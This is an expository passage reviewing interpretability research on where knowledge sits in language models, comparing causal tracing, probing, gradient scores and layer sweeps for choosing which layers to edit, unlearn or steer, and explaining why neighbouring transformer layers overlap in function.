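Hase and colleagues tested the connection for individual facts in 2023. They sampled about a tenth of CounterFact, a collection of facts that Meng and colleagues had paired with false alternatives, and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing with a window of five layers and took the largest effect at each layer. They then used ROME to insert the false alternative at layer 6 and, in separate edits, at eight other layers ranging from the first to the last.

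For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit in GPT-J. Some facts peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. ROME could still rewrite these facts. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last.

Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 tended to be slightly harder to rewrite there, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. It should have been positive if edits worked best where a fact's trace is strongest. In a regression over all facts and layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

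The choice of layer mattered less than the 94.7% suggests. ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer but the last, so most of the variance that the choice of layer explains probably comes from failures at that one layer, and there was little other variance for tracing to explain. The paraphrase score is a fairer test because it varied more. For that score, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. That gain is statistically significant but too small to help in choosing a layer.

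The result was similar in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, with a window of ten layers, and when the team located facts by setting activations to zero. It also held for the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers, which counts against the idea that edits work at any layer because every layer holds part of every fact.

The best layer also depended on what the team measured. They had the original model write short descriptions of each subject, then checked whether the edited model assigned those descriptions a lower probability. By this measure, later layers were generally safer to edit, whereas most other scores were better when earlier layers were edited.

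### Erasing, amplifying and forcing a fact

Tracing measures what brings the old answer back, so it might be more useful for edits that act on the old answer directly. Hase and colleagues tried four other editing problems, each closer to tracing in some respect. In their example, the standard edit changes the model's completion of "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" from "Spain" to "Sweden".

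- Tracing Reversal trains the model to give whatever answer it gave when the subject was noisy.
- Fact Erasure lowers the probability of "Spain".
- Fact Amplification raises the probability of "Spain".
- Fact Forcing adds noise to the subject and trains the model to answer "Spain" regardless, which is almost the same task as tracing.

The table shows what share of the variance in the rewrite score was explained by the choice of layer, and how many percentage points the tracing effect added to that share. Fine-tuning here means ordinary training of five adjacent layers, with a cap on how much each weight can change.

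| Editing problem | ROME: layer alone | ROME: added by tracing | Fine-tuning: layer alone | Fine-tuning: added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard edit | 94.7% | 0.1 | 77.5% | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | 29.4% | 1.5 | 75.1% | 0.1 |
| Fact Erasure | 85.7% | 0.0 | 69.8% | 0.2 |
| Fact Amplification | 88.0% | 0.0 | 42.4% | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | 42.2% | 0.3 | 63.4% | 3.2 |

Erasure is the closest of these tasks to removing a concept, and tracing did not help with it. Tracing helped most with Fact Forcing, which has no practical purpose. Even there, always editing the same early-to-middle layer would have worked better than choosing layers by tracing.

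### Why an edit can work away from the source

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. If several MLPs push the residual stream towards "Seattle", a large enough vector from another layer can push it towards "Paris" without changing those MLPs, and ROME searches for such a vector. The team writes, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this is puzzling, because rearranging a transformer's layers usually makes it work much worse, which suggests that it should matter where information enters the stream.

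Another reason is that tracing tests activations, while ROME changes weights. A clean activation at layer 15 includes what the first 14 layers computed about the subject, so restoring it can bring back the right answer even if layer 15's own weights contributed little. Tracing thus shows where information about the answer passes through the network, but it doesn't establish which weights an editor should change.

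The experiments covered short English prompts and two models with at most 6 billion parameters, so the result might not apply to other kinds of knowledge or to larger models. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite result, that edits were better and more specific at places with larger tracing effects. But for spoken facts, the two options it compares used the same layers, 27 to 29, and differed only in which word of the subject they targeted. That result supports using tracing to choose a token position, which Hase and colleagues also consider reasonable. For text, the two options differed in both word and layer, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

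### Removing a fact where the model looks it up

An edit that overrides an answer may be good enough for correcting a fact, but it is a problem for removal because the old information is still in the model. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that localisation does help with removal, provided researchers look for the right thing.

In the "lookup" stage, MLPs add a subject's attributes to the residual stream. In the "extraction" stage, later attention heads and MLPs turn one of those attributes into an answer. Causal tracing scores components by their effect on the final output, so it could favour those involved in extraction. If an edit disables extraction for only one style of question, the attribute is still in the residual stream, and the model can still retrieve it when the question is asked in another style.

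The team used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and a set of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes for the sport at every layer and chose the MLPs in the layers where accuracy rose steeply, which were layers 2–7 in Gemma-7B and 2–8 in the other two. The answers in CounterFact are too varied for such probes, so there they used patching. They first found the components that directly affect the answer's score, then the MLPs that affect the score through those components.

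They fine-tuned only the selected components, with separate loss terms for the facts to change, the facts to keep and ordinary text. The components selected by lookup, by output tracing and at random had the same number of parameters. In one test they tried to make the models forget every basketball player's sport. They checked the result with the training prompt and with multiple-choice questions, which they had not used in training. The figures are accuracy in percent.

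| Components trained | Forgotten facts, training prompt | Forgotten facts, multiple choice | Retained facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

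The problem is clearest with attribution patching, a fast, gradient-based approximation to activation patching. When the components it selected were trained, the models never gave the right sport on the training prompt but still chose it in 77% of the multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup MLPs instead reduced this to 11%.

The advantage over training the whole model without any localisation is much smaller. The model scores 11.0% with localisation and 19.6% without it, both below the 25% expected by chance on four-option questions. A model that had only learned to avoid the answer "basketball" would also score below 25%, because every forgotten athlete played basketball.

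In another test, Guo and colleagues assigned a wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes, which a model cannot learn by avoiding one word. On multiple-choice questions, models edited at the lookup MLPs gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. The team then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. But edits to the whole model, all the MLPs or a random selection also resisted retraining fairly well, so this test is stronger evidence against causal tracing than for lookup.

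Probing gave similar results. After edits guided by output tracing, a probe could still identify the true sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy, while probes were least accurate after the lookup edits. This evidence is partly circular because the team had used probes for the sport to select the lookup layers.

On CounterFact, attribution patching selected 60% of the parameters in the extraction MLPs but only 9% of those in the lookup MLPs, while causal tracing selected 30% and 36%. Both methods therefore missed most of the lookup stage and used part of their budget on components that only read out the answer.

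These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who also found causal tracing to be a poor guide to which layers to edit. Hase and colleagues scored their edits mainly on the original prompt and close paraphrases, where an edit can succeed just by overriding the answer. Finding the lookup stage helps mostly when the question changes format.

### Separate scores for MLPs and attention

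Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, still use causal tracing for unlearning, but they score the MLP and the attention part of each layer separately. They argue that a score for the whole layer could lead an editor to a layer that matters because of its attention, which handles context for every kind of text. For component $m$ of layer $l$, the score is

$$\text{CE}_m^l = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}\right)$$

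the average recovery in the right answer's probability over $B$ prompts and $T$ token positions.

Fang and colleagues choose layers by position as well as score. They found that the first few high-scoring layers deal mostly with generic features, and that the last few are where the network begins combining information. They therefore list the layers with the highest MLP scores, start at the middle one and move deeper until they find a block of adjacent layers, more than half of which are on the list. This procedure selected layers 6 to 9, and KUDA updates only the last matrix of the MLP in each.

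To test the choice, the team ran the same unlearning method on other blocks of layers. Editing layers 12–15 or 21–24 did not remove the knowledge effectively, but within layers 4 to 9, the exact choice made little difference. Tracing was useful here for finding a range of layers rather than a particular layer.

The band was also not specific to the hazardous knowledge. Because the MLP scores looked much the same on different datasets, Fang and colleagues traced each model only once, on 1,000 general facts, and planned to reuse the scores for any forget set. Their procedure would therefore pick the same layers for virology as for the Harry Potter books. Tracing took about two to three hours per model, while one pass of unlearning took 6 to 12 minutes.

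KUDA did better overall than RMU. On Qwen3-8B, it reduced accuracy on hazardous questions to 27.1% and kept MMLU at 68.9%, compared with 35.3% and 60.0% for RMU. On Zephyr-7B, the two were nearly equal. KUDA also uses a different loss and filters out weight changes that would disturb retained knowledge, so better layer selection may account for only part of the difference.

### Tracing and editing in masked diffusion models

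Park and Jo compared tracing with editing in masked diffusion models. These models start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill it in over several steps, in any order, and can use the text on both sides of each position. The two main models were LLaDA-8B, which its developers trained from scratch, and Dream-7B, which started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model.

The team moved a block of four edited layers through each model, one layer at a time, and compared the success of the edits with the tracing effect over the same layers. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, because in Dream the tracing effect declined after the early-to-middle layers while edits kept working in much deeper ones. Unreliable tracing probably doesn't explain the low correlation, since two other ways of locating the fact in Dream, one based on gradients and one on zeroing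 MLP outputs, both correlated with tracing at 0.98.

The figure for LLaDA is compatible with Hase and colleagues' results because it compares averages over many facts. It shows that tracing can find a good region for facts in general in one model, but the figure for Dream shows that this cannot be relied on in other models. Park and Jo therefore chose the layers by trying them all on 500 facts. The best blocks were layers 4–7 in both diffusion models, 1–4 in Llama-3-8B and 7–10 in Qwen2.5-7B. Dream has the same architecture as Qwen and inherited its weights, yet their best blocks share only layer 7.

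Even with well-chosen layers, edits to LLaDA often failed when the new answer was several tokens long. This happened because the edits were fitted only to a fully blank answer, while the model also has to continue from half-filled ones. Including half-filled answers in the fitting raised success on four-token answers from 39% to 73%, with the same layers and number of fitting steps.

### Whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located

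Researchers often support a claim about which part of a model produces a behaviour by editing that part and showing that the behaviour changes, as Meng and colleagues did. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested how much such a result proves in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 attention heads each. An earlier study had used probes to find the heads that best separate true answers from false ones, then made a model more truthful by adding a steering vector at a few of them.

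Wang and Veitch repeated this with 16 heads and compared them with random sets of 16. With standard steering vectors, the probed heads did far better, and steering random heads often had no visible effect. This is weaker evidence that truthfulness is located in the probed heads than it appears, because the vectors came from the same activations as the probes and may have been poor vectors for the other heads.

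They therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers to the same questions. If $o$ is the combined output of all the heads in a layer, the edit changes the stream to

$$x' = x + \langle a, o\rangle \sum_{h \in H} W_h b_h$$

where $H$ is the set of heads under test, $W_h$ is the matrix that carries head $h$'s output into the stream, and training adjusts the vectors $a$ and $b_h$. The vector $b_h$ sets the direction of the push at each head, and $a$ makes its strength depend on the input.

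Editing the probed heads this way worked about as well as training the output matrices of every attention layer, but editing random sets of 16 heads often worked just as well. The team then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them matched the full training, though none of the five had high probe accuracy. Since several unrelated heads can each control the behaviour almost perfectly, a successful edit to one head does not show that the behaviour is located there. The probed heads had a slight advantage only on multiple-choice scores, which depend on the probabilities of fixed answers rather than on what the model writes.

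Making a model more truthful requires pushing it in that direction, and edits in many parts of the network can do that. Removal may depend more on location. In the basketball test, editing random components left the model with 95% accuracy on the facts it was supposed to forget. However, Guo and colleagues reused the learning rate they had chosen for causal tracing instead of tuning one for the random components, even though they had found that the best rate depended strongly on which components they trained. Some of that failure may therefore come from the learning rate rather than the location.

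## Ranking layers by gradients and trial edits

Neither probing nor causal tracing reliably finds the best layer to edit. An editor can instead make the edit at every layer, score each edited model and keep the best. This layer sweep requires no theory of where the concept is located, but it requires many edits, and its results can be misleading if the editor uses the same data to choose the layer and to evaluate it. Gradient methods estimate the ranking of layers without making the edits.

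### The cost of a sweep

*Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) steered three models towards five behaviours, such as sycophancy, on two-choice questions. Trying 22 layers at five strengths each took 110 runs for every combination of model and behaviour. Searching over sets of layers takes far more runs. One of the methods in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) tests every set of up to three layers, and a model with 32 layers has 4,960 sets of exactly three.

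A cheap score can shorten the list of layers to try. Hundia and colleagues project the training activations onto the steering vector, which gives each example a single coordinate $\kappa$, and compute

$$d' = \frac{|\bar\kappa_{+} - \bar\kappa_{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{var}\kappa_{+} + \operatorname{var}\kappa_{-}\right)}}$$

where $+$ and $-$ mark examples with and without the behaviour. This resembles Henry's separation score but ignores spread in directions unrelated to the steering vector. It needs no extra runs of the model, because building the vector already requires the activations.

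Steering only at the layer with the highest $d'$ took 5 runs and gave a median of 83% of the full sweep's improvement. Trying the top three layers took 15 runs and gave 97%. When the models wrote free text, the top three gave a median of 90–100%, depending on which tokens supplied the vector. The shortcut worked worst for hallucination. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering at the top-ranked layer raised accuracy from 0.36 to 0.48, while the best layer in the full sweep reached 0.80. The team had left out layers below 10 and above 31 because earlier work found them hard to steer, which made the ranking easier.

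### Keeping the test data out of the choice

The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, because it is partly due to luck. Hundia and colleagues had 50 test questions per behaviour, which gives a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points at 80% accuracy. With that much noise, a sweep over 22 layers could easily pick a mediocre one. They therefore built the vectors from 300 training examples, chose the layer and strength on 50 validation questions, and used the test questions only to report the result.

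Held-out training data can be enough to choose a layer. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which adds steering vectors to a model during training, recommends training for a quarter of an epoch at each candidate layer and comparing the results on 500 held-out training examples. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this method selected layer 15, which was also the best layer on the test data.

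Some studies choose layers using the test data to find out how well a perfect selector could do. For example, the exhaustive search in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* uses the test labels to pick the best set of layers for each input. An editor could not do this for new inputs.

### Golden layers

In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tested whether editing one fixed layer works almost as well as finding the best layer for each fact, which requires a new sweep every time. They used three models, five datasets and R-ROME, a version of ROME that is more stable over repeated edits. For each fact, they edited at every layer and recorded the best result. They then found the "golden layer", the single layer with the best average over the dataset.

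The table shows rewrite accuracy (the share of tokens in the new answer that the edited model predicts correctly) for four of the datasets. In each cell, the first figure is for the golden layer and the second is for each fact's own best layer.

| Dataset | GPT-2 XL | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZSRE | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.967 / 0.969 | 0.976 / 1.000 |
| WikiBio | 0.826 / 0.890 | 0.991 / 1.000 | 0.854 / 0.930 |
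| WikiRecent | 0.989 / 0.997 | 0.979 / 0.990 | 0.979 / 0.999 |
| Counterfact | 0.987 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

Datta and colleagues report that the difference was not statistically significant in five of the 15 comparisons, although their table marks six. Most of the other gaps were small. The main exceptions were GPT-2 XL and Gemma-3 on WikiBio, which has long biographical answers. Even there, the golden layer in GPT-2 XL scored higher than the layer chosen by causal tracing (0.826 versus 0.689).

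Both figures in each cell are biased upward, because the team chose the golden layer and the individual best layers on the test data. The gaps are also small partly because rewriting is easy. Hase and colleagues had found that ROME could rewrite facts at almost any layer of GPT-J. In Llama-2, layers that Datta and colleagues picked at random averaged 0.958 on ZSRE, barely below the golden layer. Random layers did worse in GPT-2 XL (0.854) and Gemma-3 (0.820), so the choice of layer matters more in those models.

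The golden layer can also depend on the measure. For ZSRE in GPT-2 XL, layer 19 was best for the original prompts, layer 17 for rewordings, and layer 47, the last, for leaving unrelated facts unchanged. The last layer may do well on that measure because edits there have little effect on anything.

Datta and colleagues conclude that golden layers depend on the model but hardly on the data. The evidence is strongest for GPT-2 XL, where the best layers for rewriting were between 15 and 19 on all five datasets. In Gemma-3 they ranged from 13 to 35, though many layers were nearly tied. *HiEdit* (2026) gives some evidence against their conclusion. It learns to choose layers for each fact, and in a comparison of only 32 facts in Llama-3-8B, it tended to choose layers 20 and 24 for facts about music but 14 and 15 for facts about diseases.

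### Finding the golden layer on a proxy dataset

An editor doesn't have the test data in advance, so Datta and colleagues repeated the sweep on a proxy dataset, about 10% of each collection, and tested the chosen layer on the rest. Its rewrite accuracy was usually close to that of the best layer. The largest gap was for ZSRE in Gemma-3, where layer 27, chosen on the proxy, scored 0.933 and the best layer scored 0.976.

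The proxy can come from a different dataset than the intended edits. On average, rewrite accuracy differed by only 0.018 from that with a proxy from the same dataset, and sometimes the other dataset's proxy did better. But when short Counterfact facts were the proxy for WikiBio in Gemma-3, accuracy was 0.681 instead of 0.852. The proxy should therefore resemble the intended edits, especially in the length of the answers.

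### Layer Gradient Analysis and SaLEM

A proxy makes the sweep smaller, but the editor still has to try every layer. Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA), which Datta and colleagues propose, estimates the golden layer without making any edits. For each fact $i$ in the proxy set, it computes two gradients with respect to the MLP weights of each layer $l$. The first, $g_{l,i}$, is the gradient of the model's ordinary prediction loss on the query followed by the old answer. The second, $g'_{l,i}$, is the same for the query followed by the new answer. Each gradient lists how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. LGA multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and sums over all $n$ facts:

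$$\text{score}(l) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_{l,i}^{\top}\, g'_{l,i}$$

Dividing by $n$ would turn this into an average without changing the ranking. LGA discards layers with outlying scores and selects the highest-scoring of the rest.

The score is large when both losses are sensitive to a layer's weights and the two gradients point in similar directions. Although the edit must replace one answer with the other, Datta and colleagues justify favoring similar directions by the size of the edit required. To a first approximation, lowering the new answer's loss by $\delta$ requires changing the weights by at least $\delta / \|g'\|$. A high score guarantees that $\|g'\|$ is not too small, so a small edit could be enough.

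But this argument would equally support ranking layers by $\|g'\|$ directly, without the old answer. In a test on WikiBio, that ranking selected layers that did exactly as well as LGA's in Llama-2 and Gemma-3, but in GPT-2 XL rewrite accuracy fell from 0.748 to 0.406. The old answer's gradient can therefore help a lot, for reasons the derivation doesn't explain.

SaLEM (Salient Layers Editing Model) is an earlier gradient method from *Correcting Language Model Outputs by Editing Salient Layers* (Mishra, Soliman and colleagues, 2024). It scores each layer by the average absolute gradient of its weights, using the loss on examples that the model gets wrong. It then edits the highest-scoring layer with MEND, a small trained network that converts gradients into weight changes. On a fact-checking dataset, editing this one layer was as accurate as standard MEND, which edits three layers chosen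 by hand, and did less damage. Editing three layers chosen by SaLEM did equally little damage, so the improvement did not come from editing fewer layers.

Mishra and colleagues also report slightly better results than ROME on CounterFact. That comparison changes the editing method as well as the layer. Datta and colleagues compared the selection methods with the same editor, and on WikiBio the rewrite accuracies were:

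| Model | Causal tracing | SaLEM | LGA | Golden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.689 | 0.406 | 0.748 | 0.826 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.956 | 0.991 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.682 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 0.854 |

LGA's advantage was usually smaller than this. In tests of three editing methods on GPT-2 XL, it raised the overall score, which combines all the measures, by an average of 1.9% compared with tracing and 29.4% compared with SaLEM. Those averages leave out WikiRecent, where SaLEM beat LGA with all three editors.

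In GPT-2 XL, LGA was between 30 and over 60 times faster than a sweep of the proxy set. SaLEM was about as fast as LGA, while tracing was sometimes no faster than the sweep. However, a sweep over just 30 WikiBio facts found the best layer in GPT-2 XL, while LGA closed less than half of the gap between tracing and that layer. The sweep may well be worth running if each edit takes little compute and the editor will reuse the layer for many facts.

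### SLUG and the direction of the retain gradient

LGA compares an old answer with a new one, but unlearning often has no new answer. SLUG (Single Layer Unlearning Gradient), by Cai, Tan and Asif (2024), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, compares the forget set with the retain set instead. With $g_f$ and $g_r$ as the gradients of the forget and retain losses for layer $l$, and $\theta_l$ as its weights, it computes two scores:

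$$\text{importance}(l) = \frac{\|g_f\|}{\|\theta_l\|}, \qquad \text{alignment}(l) = \frac{g_f^{\top} g_r}{\|g_f\|\,\|g_r\|}$$

Importance measures how sensitive forgetting is to the layer's weights, relative to their size. Alignment is the cosine similarity between the gradients for the forget set and the retain set. If it is high, a step that makes the model worse on the forget set also makes it worse on the retain set.

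SLUG keeps every layer that no other layer beats on both scores (the Pareto front). It then tries editing each of these layers by moving the layer's weights along the forget gradient, which it computes only once. A binary search tests ten step sizes. SLUG chooses the edit with the lowest accuracy on the forget set, breaking ties in favor of the one that best preserves other abilities.

The table describes an invented model with three layers. The last column, $\text{alignment}\times\|g_r\|/\|g_f\|$, is a first approximation of how much the retain loss rises when a step along the forget gradient raises the forget loss by 1.

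| Layer | $\lVert g_f\rVert$ | $\lVert g_r\rVert$ | $\lVert\theta_l\rVert$ | Importance | Alignment | Rise in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 40 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Layer A has the largest forget gradient and the highest importance, so it needs the smallest change in weights. But the same amount of forgetting does eight times as much damage at A as at B. Layer C drops out because B is better on both scores, and trial edits would then probably favour B over A. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) ranks layers by the ratio $\|g_f\|/\|g_r\|$, which is 1 for both A and B because it ignores the gradients' directions.

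Cai and colleagues found a similar pattern in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They made it forget five celebrities, one at a time. Each choice below reduced accuracy on the forgotten person to zero. The figures are percent accuracy on two other tests.

| Weights updated | General images | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Layer chosen by importance alone | 21.0 | 42.0 |
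| Layer chosen by alignment alone | 31.1 | 54.2 |
| Random layer | 33.4 | 52.9 |
| All layers | 59.7 | 53.7 |
| Layer chosen by SLUG | 60.0 | 58.3 |

Choosing layers by importance alone was worse than choosing them at random. Updating all layers preserved accuracy on general images almost as well as SLUG did, so SLUG's choice helped mainly with faces, which were closest to what the model had to forget.

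SLUG chose its step size using 5% of the test images, which is a mild form of tuning on the test data. This probably made little difference, since using all the test images raised accuracy on general images by only 0.1 points.

### What a gradient cannot predict

A gradient predicts the effect of a very small change to the current weights. A real edit can be large enough to make that prediction inaccurate, which is why SLUG still needs trial edits. Gradients can also underweight facts the model has learned well. When a model gives an answer a probability close to 1, the gradient of that answer's loss is close to zero, so the fact adds little to LGA's sum.

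Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, tested a gradient ranking on ResNet-18, an image classifier that is not a transformer. The test compared every way of choosing three of the network's seven groups of layers to retrain in order to correct errors. The three groups with the largest gradients on misclassified images came 11th out of 35 combinations, which is no better than chance. This reversed a claim in an earlier version of the paper. Retraining layers with small gradients did the most harm, in the worst case adding 20 more errors than it fixed. A gradient ranking may therefore be more useful for ruling layers out than for picking the best ones.

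A golden layer for rewriting a fact may also be a poor layer for removing it, since an edit can override the old fact without erasing it. Even a layer that strongly affects the old answer may be unsuitable. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) removes knowledge of particular people from models that handle images and text. Causal tracing showed a strong peak in the attention layers, but updating them hardly reduced what the model knew about those people. Updating the MLPs with the highest tracing scores worked much better. SLUG scores forgetting directly, but Cai and colleagues did not test it on text-only language models, and they warn that attacks might still recover what it appears to remove.

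Researchers rarely know which weights store a piece of knowledge, so it is hard to check whether any of these scores finds them. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that using one localisation method to grade another only measures whether they agree. It therefore trains knowledge into weights chosen in advance, so that researchers can compare those weights with the ones an unlearning method targets.

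## Why neighbouring layers share functions

Edits often work almost equally well at several adjacent layers. Hase and colleagues found that ROME could rewrite facts at nearly every layer of GPT-J they tried, and Fang and colleagues found that the exact choice within layers 4 to 9 made little difference to unlearning. This is largely because each layer adds a fairly small vector to a running total, the residual stream, so adjacent layers receive nearly the same input and training can spread the computation of one feature across several of them.

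### Small additions to a shared total

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, start from the sum that a transformer computes. If $g_l(x_l)$ is everything that layer $l$ adds after reading the stream $x_l$, the final vector is

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} g_l(x_l)$$

Each layer's input includes the outputs of earlier layers, so deleting a layer can change the later terms in the sum as well as removing its own. Removing one of many terms would hardly change the total by itself. Deleting layer $l$ also means that the next layer receives $x_l$ instead of $x_{l+1}$, but if those two vectors are nearly equal, the next layer still computes nearly what it would have computed with layer $l$ in place.

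*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* measured what each layer adds to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B. Relative to the stream, these additions shrank sharply around the middle of the network and stayed small until the last few layers. In most of the first half, they tended to oppose what was already in the stream, which erases features, while in the second half they pointed in a similar direction to it, which strengthens them. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed what later layers added, yet second-half layers mattered about as much to the final prediction as earlier ones. They seem to make useful corrections without relying much on each other.

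This fits the iterative inference hypothesis, which *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) describes as the idea that each layer slightly improves the prediction instead of building an entirely new representation. For example, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) report in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the top-ranked tokens in early layers are mostly very common words, which later layers replace with words that suit the context.

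A toy calculation shows how this affects an edit. Suppose a model answers "Seattle" whenever the stream's component along some direction $v$ exceeds 1.8, and layers 10, 11 and 12 add 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 along $v$.

| Change | Total along $v$ | Does the model answer "Seattle"? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | Yes |
| Remove layer 10's part | 1.9 | Yes |
| Remove layer 11's part | 2.1 | Yes |
| Remove layer 12's part | 2.2 | Yes |
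| Remove the parts of layers 10 and 11 | 0.9 | No |
| Add −2.0 at any one of the three layers | 1.1 | No |

Testing the three layers one at a time would suggest that none of them matters, even though they produce the answer together, because the other two still produce it when one is removed. An edit that stops one layer from contributing fails for the same reason. A large enough push in the opposite direction works at any of the three, but the other two still contribute their parts of the old answer. An editor can therefore get a new answer by editing almost any layer in the group, but has to edit at least two to remove the old one.

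The calculation assumes that the remaining layers add the same amounts after the edit. In a real model they may add more, which partly restores the answer, or they may add less if they only strengthen a feature that is already present.

### Similar activations, and how much they prove

The commonest evidence of overlap compares the residual stream at different layers. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether texts that have similar activations at one layer also have similar activations at another. If the rows of $H$ and $H'$ are the activations for the same texts at two layers, with the average subtracted from each column, then

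$$\text{CKA}(H,H') = \frac{\|H'^{\top}H\|_F^2}{\|H^{\top}H\|_F\,\|H'^{\top}H'\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

Usama and Jung (2026) used CKA to measure the similarity of every pair of layers in 13 language models in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*. Nearly all adjacent pairs scored at least 0.8, including all 31 in Llama-3.1-8B and 32 of 35 (91%) in Qwen3-8B. Non-adjacent pairs reached 0.8 less often in both of these models. In Qwen3-8B, 128 of 595 did (22%). In Llama-3.1-8B, 81% did, so the similarity extends over most of that network. Usama and Jung emphasise that similar non-adjacent pairs are 3.6 to 15.9 times as numerous as similar adjacent ones, but a deep model has far more non-adjacent pairs to begin with.

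The residual stream is highly similar at neighbouring layers partly because each layer adds to it rather than replacing it. Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, so that no two layers do the same thing. The stream after ten layers and the stream after eleven still have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{10/11}$, or about 0.95, because they share ten vectors.

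Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, worked out how far this effect goes. Their effective depth combines the CKA values for all pairs of layers into one number, which equals the number of layers $L$ if the states are all unrelated and 1 if they are all alike. Layers that add completely unrelated vectors give

$$\frac{2L}{L+1}$$

which is always below 2. Fifteen of the 16 models they measured scored lower still, largely because the layers' additions were correlated. That might look like evidence of shared functions. However, a Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, which has learned nothing, has an effective depth of about 1.1, compared with about 1.5 for the trained model. Correlated additions can therefore arise without any learned overlap, perhaps because all the layers read nearly the same input.

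*Accordion* (2026) shows the difference between states and additions more directly. Its model runs some layers twice with the same weights. In layers 7 to 12, the stream had a cosine similarity above 0.967 between the two passes, but the MLP additions on the second pass were nearly at right angles to those on the first. Removing the second-pass additions made the model's predictions worse, so the same weights can make different, useful additions even when their inputs are almost identical.

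CKA does not change when one layer's activations are rotated as a whole. Two layers can therefore have a CKA close to 1 while a concept points in different directions in each, and Henry found that concept directions do turn considerably over a few layers. A high CKA is not enough reason to take a direction from one layer and project it out at the next.

### Skipping, reordering and repeating layers

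Tests that change the network's structure give stronger evidence, because they measure the effect on the output. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models without retraining. The models kept 72–95% of their original next-token accuracy, although deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic. In the middle of the network, swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting one layer.

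Lad and colleagues suggest that residual connections let training form an ensemble of many shallow paths through the network, so losing one path rarely changes the outcome. They divide the network into four stages with fuzzy boundaries. The model first joins tokens into words and names, then builds up features, turns those features into candidate predictions, and finally sharpens the choice between them. On this account, neighbouring layers overlap most within a stage and may have less in common across a boundary.

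Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged many middle layers at once. They compared the layers to painters on an assembly line who each add a few strokes to the same canvas. Most of their tests used Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, with its weights unchanged:

- Skipping a run of middle layers lowered benchmark scores gradually.
- Running them in reverse or in random order did less harm than skipping them.
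- Running them in parallel, on the same input, and averaging the results also beat skipping in the median over all benchmarks. Scores declined gradually on every benchmark except mathematical word problems.
- Replacing them all with copies of the centre layer was the worst change of all, and scores soon fell to the level of guessing.

The middle layers can therefore use each other's output, and their exact order often isn't critical. But copies of one layer could not replace the rest, so the layers do different things. Order mattered more for tasks that need step-by-step reasoning than for tests of common sense.

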